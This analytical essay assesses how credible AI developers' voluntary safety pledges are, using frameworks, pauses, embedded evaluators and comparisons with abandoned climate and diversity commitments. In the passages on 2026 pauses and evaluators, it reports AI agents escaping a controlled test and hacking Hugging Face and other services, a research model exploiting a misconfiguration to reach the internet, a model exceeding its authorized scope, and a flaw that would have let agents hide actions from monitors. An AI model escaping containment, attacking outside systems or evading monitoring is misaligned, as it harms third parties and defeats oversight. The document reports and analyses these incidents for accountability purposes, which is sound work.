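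The framework's text may also change soon. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company during a test (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the meantime, it has published more detailed rules for its own operations. In August, it said its new monitoring system was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). On November 18, it said it trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so (日本時事新聞 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

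OpenAI's thirty-five-second limit for a shutdown is as specific as the pizza shop's thirty-minute limit for a delivery, but if a shutdown took two minutes, OpenAI's engineers would know and its customers wouldn't.

Besides their main safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a document that explains how they comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, similarly distinguishes its compliance framework from the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic's compliance framework for having no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

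### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

As they stood in 2025, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had quite different weaknesses.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one for misuse, the company releases it only after an internal governance body has accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The public can see the release but not the safety case, which the company judges itself. The February 2025 version also had a broad escape clause, under which Google DeepMind might follow its own protocols only if others in the field adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it could apply without any particular release by a competitor.

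Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 contained some of the bluntest instructions in the industry. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. If the model only gave significant help, Meta wouldn't release it until it had reduced the risk. But a model that lets a small group build a biological weapon might not count as "uniquely" enabling them if another tool already lets them do it. The promise therefore weakens when competitors are careless, as does OpenAI's condition about overall risk.

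Meta releases some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run those models without Meta's supervision and test them as hard as they like. This makes a breach of a pledge easier to discover, but also irreversible, because Meta can't retrieve the copies.

xAI, in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, used numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict what they believe when someone gives them a reason to. Outsiders can run MASK themselves, so this is one of the few pledges in any framework that a university laboratory could catch a company breaking. But the bar is very low, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. A pledge can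 be easy to check and still ask little of the company.

### Pledges that companies make together

Joint pledges have an additional audience, because each signatory can complain about the others. They also tend to be vaguer, since every company has to agree to the wording.

The 2023 White House commitments are the earliest of the three main examples. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally before release. They did not specify a test result that would require them to hold a model back, so a company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still keep that promise. The commitments were to last until regulation covered much the same issues. The administration that had asked for them was the obvious body to enforce them, but it left office in 2025.

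The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. The signatories agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is an if-then commitment, but each company chooses its own thresholds and may change them. The signatories also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That promise had a deadline, and METR could later name the companies that still hadn't published anything.

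On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Nothing in that description would require a company to hold back a model. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

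Even so, the accord could make other pledges easier to enforce. An auditor with enough access could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, and a president has many ways to punish a company that embarrasses him. But he might not want to, if he cares more about American companies' progress than about their promises. Similarly, voters who never wanted a war don't mind when their leader fails to carry out a threat.

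The table applies the four conditions to each of these pledges. Anthropic has two rows because its promises to delay models differ so much from its promises to publish reports.

| Pledge | Trigger | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who can revise it? | Who could punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: delaying models (2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals have strong safety measures | Rarely, because the evidence is private | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Mainly staff, and outside reviewers who can publicize it |
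| Anthropic: Risk Reports (2026) | Three to six months since the last report | Yes if a report is late, less easily if it omits something | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Customers, investors, regulators, staff |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches a capability threshold | Partly: the release is public, but most evidence about safeguards is not | OpenAI, which must announce any loosening because of a rival | Customers, regulators, staff |
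| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level | Partly: the release is public, but the safety case is not | The company | Customers, regulators, staff |
| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, or significantly help to cause one | Only after release, and best if the weights are public | The company | Regulators, investors, staff |
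| xAI: Risk Management Framework (2025) | A model fails a numerical test | Yes for the public honesty test, less easily for restricted requests | The company | Customers, regulators, staff |
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly continuing duties, with no threshold | Yes for missing public reports, rarely for poor security | Each company can withdraw | The White House, until the administration changed |
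| Seoul commitments (2024) | Each company's own risk thresholds, and a date for publishing them | Yes for a missing framework, rarely for a crossed threshold | Each company sets its own thresholds | The host governments, other signatories |
| White House accord (2026) | Duties to set up controls, an auditor and a board committee | Partly: a missing auditor is easier to see than a weak one | Each company can withdraw | The White House |

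### Promises to publish

As the table suggests, outsiders can see a missing report much more easily than a missing safeguard. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. If it hasn't appeared by March, anyone can point that out without access to internal documents.

Deadlines also make small breaches easy to identify. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. It blamed the delay on work to improve the tests. But the company was still free to revise its policy, and the next version extended the interval to six months, which made the same breach less likely.

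Some deadlines are less useful because the developer controls when they start. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally is significantly riskier than any it has publicly analyzed. But it could delay making that determination, and outsiders may not know when it has made one.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its classifiers that was at least as effective as the efforts of hundreds of outside testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 1, 2027, and records that the company completed the goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments", and says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier just because it can't reach them. Missing one would therefore be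 embarrassing but wouldn't break a promise. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomes the roadmaps and reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

A company may also promise to publish information instead of promising to act. When Anthropic describes a precaution in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore abandon the precaution without breaking this promise if it reports the change, although it says it should try hard to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase the risk. More generally, a company could release a model after reporting a serious danger and still keep a promise to publish accurate reports on time.

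Publication can still make that decision harder. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because competitors' systems would be dangerous anyway, it has to explain that reasoning in public. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. Few chief executives would want to publish such an explanation, which regulators and the company's own staff would read.

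### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic can limit what the public learns from the reports by removing trade secrets and other sensitive material, though it must disclose that it has done so. To compensate, it shows the full report to at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop present or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These are among the policy's most useful clauses because they help employees, who know the most about a breach, tell everyone else. An engineer's resignation would hurt the company much more if the engineer explained it publicly.

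Anthropic must also obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions so important that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should have reasons to be candid. They can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic or its Trust decides whether the redactions are that important, and Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review won't consider whether the results were safe.

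METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of how outside review operates. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, and METR publicly disagreed with the company about whether it might already have crossed its threshold. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important conclusions depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He argued that publishing the details would help competitors speed up too.

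Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company made this commitment unilaterally and has begun working with such evaluators. He also describes job candidates as an audience, one that companies may underestimate. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Amodei is an interested party, and his account concerns rewards for good behavior more than punishment for broken promises. Still, recruits who joined because of a practice have an obvious reason to object if it ends.

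Embedded evaluators could matter most for promises about what happens inside a company. Anthropic has introduced an experimental rule against using a new frontier model for research on building more powerful models during the first 14 days after training, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Safety research is exempt. The period is specific, but customers can't see when training ends or how researchers use the model during those 14 days. An embedded evaluator might see both, and could alert other audiences if the terms of access allowed it.

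## Which safety pledges have cost AI developers something up front?

A developer can publish a safety pledge for almost nothing, but it can also give something up before anyone tests the pledge, to show that it means it. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, examined such acts in *Decoding Intentions*. They applied the four kinds of costly signal to military AI, to governments that promise to build human rights into AI, and to companies that release large language models.

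The case study on companies in "Decoding Intentions" praises Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released a similar product, and contrasts this with the rush that followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's sunk cost was whatever it would have earned by being first, which outsiders had no way to measure.

CSET used the categories more loosely than Quek did. It defined a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That describes tied hands but not sunk costs, which are lost even if the sender keeps its word. CSET also listed licensing requirements for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, but a company that gets a license because the law requires it reveals little about its intentions. Its examples of reducible costs include investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. This fits Quek's definition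 only if the company recovers the money by keeping its promise, and it might just as well do so by selling a more reliable product.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that not all signals are intentional. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time and money, citing safety, sometimes to send a deliberate signal and sometimes because something had gone wrong. The table sorts the main examples by the kind of cost they most resemble.

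| Act | Length or amount | What continued | Over by early December 2026? | Closest kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, longer for its largest training run | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Yes | Sunk |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Work with less capable models | Yes | Sunk |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Sales of earlier models | Apparently not | Sunk |
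| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, products | No, planned to end in January | Sunk |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models in research | 14 days per model | Safety research, and other research with older models | No, a trial | Installment |
| Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work | Dozens moved, over 100 more moving | Research by the remaining staff | No | Partly sunk, partly reducible |
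| OpenAI's extra monitoring | About 20% of the computing power it monitors | Training and testing | No | Installment |
| Embedded evaluators at both companies | Continuing access | Normal work | No | Installment, and helps to tie hands |

Each act is good evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a company that didn't mean its pledge would have avoided it.

### Pauses after something went wrong

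In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and gradually resumed this work.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays",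 but gave no dollar figure.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

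OpenAI can't get the lost weeks back, so both pauses were sunk costs. But a company that cared only about profit would also have paused. OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's computers, which can lead to lawsuits and investigations, and OpenAI eventually had to notify more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents.

Suppose half of all companies mean their safety pledges, and 95 percent of those companies and 90 percent of the others would pause after an attack like this. Seeing a pause should then raise your estimate that a company is sincere only from 50 to 51 percent. A pause is stronger evidence of sincerity if it lasts longer or covers more than self-interest required, but outsiders can't easily tell how long a purely self-interested pause would have lasted.

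OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence. OpenAI halted the rollout in late September over concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI had already finished the expensive part of development and gave up the income from a release. KTVU's timeline of recent incidents, published after November 30, lists the halt but no later release.

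Still, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to log in to a supplier's systems. An opportunist might have shelved the model to avoid angering customers, particularly so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay was different because the company said no incident had prompted it. Its chief executive announced the delay in the second of two essays on the pace of AI development.

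In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate the pace of progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps on its own.

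In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei presented several voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wanted Congress to pass. The most prominent was delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

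Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay could erase almost half its lead. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Lifland (2026) puts the effect on safety much lower in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. A company might lose weeks of sales by launching a product late while its researchers go on learning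 almost as fast as before. The lost sales would then be evidence of commitment, even though the delay did little to improve safety.

Outsiders can't easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. If so, Anthropic might have given up very little by delaying. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside the company would probably expose it.

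The best evidence that Anthropic delayed pretraining is its share prospectus. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had already told investors about the delay in October and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay.

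But the delay may also have had a commercial motive. The prospectus describes it as a way to protect Anthropic's model weights and intellectual property from theft, and a company with no interest in public safety would still want to keep rivals from stealing them. The essay also gives alignment as a reason, which would matter less to an opportunistic company, but outsiders don't know how much of the six weeks security and alignment each needed.

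Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, since investors already knew about it from the prospectus. Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which also makes the rise hard to interpret.

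Anthropic has probably sacrificed more by withholding finished models. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Scripps News reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, which covers some newer models until Anthropic improves its classifiers for blocking misuse. Anthropic meanwhile released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

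An opportunistic company would have had more reason to avoid the Mythos delay than the delay in pretraining, because it could have sold the model immediately. Suppose that 60 percent of sincere companies would hold back a finished model for four months, but only 30 percent of opportunistic ones would. If you started with even odds that a company was sincere, seeing it hold back a model this way would raise the probability to 67 percent. The 60 and 30 percent figures are invented, and fear of being blamed for a cyberattack could bring them closer together.

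### Costs that keep coming

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones is an installment cost, because the company will repeat the wait with each model that advances the frontier.

The wait could matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

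But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. The temptation to end it would be strongest when the newest model could speed up research the most, which is also when the wait would do the most good. An opportunistic developer could therefore keep to the wait for the first few models and then end it. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt. Improving a model's ability to find software flaws, for example, could serve safety or other purposes.

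OpenAI's monitoring is another installment cost. Its new system inspects models' internal activity for signs of trouble and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, which it could have used for research or customers instead. An opportunist would also have some reason to pay for monitoring, because agents whose misbehavior goes undetected might attack OpenAI's own systems or expose it to legal action.

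Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company can't recover the months these employees spend away from their old projects, but it can move them back, and some of their work is ordinary security that any company of its size would need. For example, UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, which would be prudent even without a safety pledge.

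### Letting evaluators watch

Under Anthropic's pledge, embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

A company that hosts outside inspectors has to spend staff time and risk leaks of trade secrets. One that plans to break its pledges also risks being caught, so it has more reason to keep inspectors out. A sunk cost that is the same for every company doesn't deter pledge-breakers more than it deters other companies. In the earlier example, a higher chance of discovery was enough to make an opportunist keep its pledge.

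The benefit depends on what the evaluators can see and publish. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly to keep intellectual property secret. That reason is legitimate, but a company could also use it as an excuse to hide a breach.

Even limited access has revealed embarrassing facts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

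Tech Trenches reports that METR also spent from August 12 to October 29 inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic may not have minded that finding, because it supported Amodei's argument for regulation and made the company's technology look impressive. METR's report on OpenAI is therefore better evidence that a company will tolerate evaluators who publish bad news.

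### Asking for rules that bind rivals too

Both of Amodei's essays call for measures that would apply to other companies. In the second, he asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also asks it to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and to stop the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. On the same day, OpenAI called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's statement included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so issuing it cost the company little.

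Critics suspect that the developers want to write rules that protect them from competitors, which is known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Tech Trenches makes a similar case against the second essay, arguing that Anthropic can easily afford testing, evaluators and waiting periods, while a smaller company trying to catch up would have to pay for them with far less money.

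A voluntary delay could be profitable if it makes a law that would hold back rivals more likely. Suppose a delay costs a company 6 and raises the chance of such a law by 20 percentage points. If the law would be worth 40 to the company, the delay brings an expected gain of 8, leaving the company 2 ahead even if it cares nothing about safety. The delay is then weak evidence of the company's motives, however expensive it looks.

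Amodei replies that only a law can ensure that every company complies. His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could set stricter ones in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for stricter state rules or continued liability. OpenAI argues that without common standards, a cautious company will lose to reckless ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation of regulatory capture, according to UA.News, because capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public.

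Anthropic did some of its lobbying in private, however. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on subjects such as incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the part about state law.

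The draft counts against Anthropic, but it doesn't fully fit the critics' theory. A law that weak would do little to hold back smaller competitors. It would mainly have spared Anthropic stricter state rules, which suggests the company was trying to limit its own obligations more than to burden its rivals.

### What a delay leaves behind

Like any sunk cost, the delay doesn't bind Anthropic's next decision, because by January the company will have lost the six weeks whether it starts pretraining or waits longer. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, but the company sets that standard itself.

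Anthropic's other statements also leave it free to stop delaying. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI couldn't be built safely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic sometimes does more than that, but investors who relied on the prospectus couldn't complain if it did no more in future.

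Spending on safeguards can affect a company's next decision. Suppose an honest company's next model has a 30 percent chance of crossing a danger threshold, in which case holding it back would cost 30. Spending 5 on better safeguards would let the company release the model sooner, cutting the cost of holding it back to 10. The safeguards would save 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average, for a net gain of 1, even if nobody else noticed them.

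An opportunist that would release the model anyway recovers none of the 5. The safeguards are therefore a reducible cost, like a shelter that makes war easier to bear for a country that really intends to fight. If both companies instead gave up 5 in sales, they would lose the same amount, and an outsider would have a harder time telling them apart.

The safeguards also make the honest company's promise easier to keep if its incentives change. Suppose managers would lose 30 by waiting, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is 20. The penalty won't stop them, but it will if safeguards reduce the loss from waiting to 10. Revenue the company has already lost doesn't change how much it would lose from the next delay.

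This argument works best for safeguards that have little use except in keeping a safety promise. Protecting model weights doesn't fit well, because an opportunistic developer would also want to prevent theft. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons are a better example, since they bring in few customers and sometimes annoy legitimate ones. If the classifiers work, Anthropic can release a model without letting users exploit its most dangerous knowledge, so it gives up much less by keeping its promise to withhold an unprotected model.

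## What has it cost companies to go back on their pledges?

The worked example used an invented penalty for breaking a pledge. The real penalty is hard to estimate because few AI developers have abandoned a safety pledge so far. But hundreds of companies have missed or dropped public targets for cutting carbon emissions, and researchers have studied what happened to those companies.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

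Jiang, Kim and Lu's *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, which collects climate disclosures. A target counted as "disappeared" if the company hadn't reached it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
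|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Finnair, Finland's national airline, left its 2020 climate target out of that year's financial statements and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Among targets that companies stopped reporting, the researchers could calculate some results from disclosed emissions, and 63 percent of those targets would have been missed. Some companies may have replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic explains few of them.

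When companies missed their targets, their share prices and trading volumes didn't change significantly in the three days around the release of the results. Nor did they receive significantly worse environmental ratings, more hostile press or more shareholder proposals than companies that met their targets. Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that investors had reacted earlier, or had forgiven companies because of the pandemic or because their targets were ambitious, but none accounted for the result. With only 88 failures to study, they could have overlooked a small penalty, but probably not a large one.

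Headlines mentioned the missed targets of two companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2 percent worse. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could have moved the shares, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern. If such a headline costs a company 5 percent of its market value, the average penalty for missing a target would be about 0.11 percent, because only two of the 88 companies that missed got one. It would be about 0.02 percent if you include the 320 companies whose targets disappeared.

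The few penalties fell only on companies that admitted their failure. Of the 26 that did so in their own sustainability reports, three (about one in nine) received press coverage.

But announcing a target brought better press and environmental ratings. A company could therefore gain from making a pledge and lose almost nothing by breaking it. In the worked example, an opportunist that faces no penalty always bluffs. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence of this in practice, as companies that set their targets later tended to have worse environmental records, perhaps because they had noticed that nobody was checking.

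Share prices are an imperfect measure of punishment for dropping a pledge, because investors may dislike the pledge itself. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterward, and fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible. Their study of the 2020 targets found no significant reaction to announcements, but in a sample of only 90 companies. If investors see a credible pledge as an expense, they may be pleased when the company drops it, even if its customers and staff are angry.

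### Experiments on abandoned programs

An experiment can separate the reaction to a broken pledge from everything else that happens to a company. Some of the most useful recent experiments concern diversity programs, which many American companies have cut under political pressure. In *Social initiatives and stakeholder perceptions* (2026), Berge, Berge and Kolstad planned to ask 1,600 Americans how willing they would be to work for a fictional retailer. A quarter would read that the retailer had never had a diversity program, and a quarter that it had started one and kept it. The rest would read that it had started one and dropped it, either for economic reasons or because of political pressure.

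In an experiment reported on the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where researchers register their studies, respondents were more willing to work for a retailer if it kept its program than if it had never had one. But if it dropped the program for economic reasons, they were less willing than if the program had never existed, and political pressure reduced their willingness further. This was mainly because the company no longer seemed authentic.

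Dropping the program didn't improve conservatives' opinion of the company either, even though they had disliked the program. Liberals had liked it and disliked its removal. Similarly, an AI developer that abandons a safety pledge can't assume that people who thought the pledge was silly will reward the developer for dropping it.

Excuses may also help companies less than they helped the presidents in the experiments on threats. *Diversity, equity, and inclusion regression* (2026) describes four experiments in which 1,375 Black Americans saw an organization as less genuinely committed if it had removed or watered down its diversity statement than if it had kept it. This was true even when they read about state laws against such policies or about other organizations retreating too, which is much the same excuse an AI developer makes when it points to its competitors.

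These respondents only said what they thought, which takes less effort than acting on it, but some consumers do act. After Target cut back its diversity program, a planned 30-day boycott turned into a year-long one, according to HR Dive. Target's performance dropped, though a separate controversy over a Halloween costume added to its troubles. A shopper angry with Target can go to another store the same afternoon, but a business that has built its software around one company's AI model may need months to switch.

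### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its models (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with the more conditional ones described earlier, citing competition and a lack of regulation.

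Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and version 2 also contained a clause on competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Thezvi argues that the 2026 change went well beyond this clause, because Anthropic no longer has to wait for a competitor to meet that condition.

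Still, Anthropic announced the change before the old pledge required it to pause. Rewriting a pledge in public is different from ignoring it, and thezvi gives Anthropic credit for saying so in advance.

Much of the press still treated the change as a retreat. The *Wall Street Journal*'s headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and *TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its main safety policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it was making "any kind of U-turn".

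Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps in Anthropic's revised rules, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, was more critical. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls Anthropic's case the most important the group has found, because current laws can't deal with a company that simply changes its rules.

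The Anthropic employees whom thezvi quotes defended the new policy, some with regret. Drake Thomas thought it was an improvement but felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original. He admitted that Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment.

The harshest reactions came from people who follow AI safety closely. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He thought the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

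Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise. He said the company and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas disputed some of this but agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. Anthropic keeps the benefit of any work already done by people who joined because of the promise.

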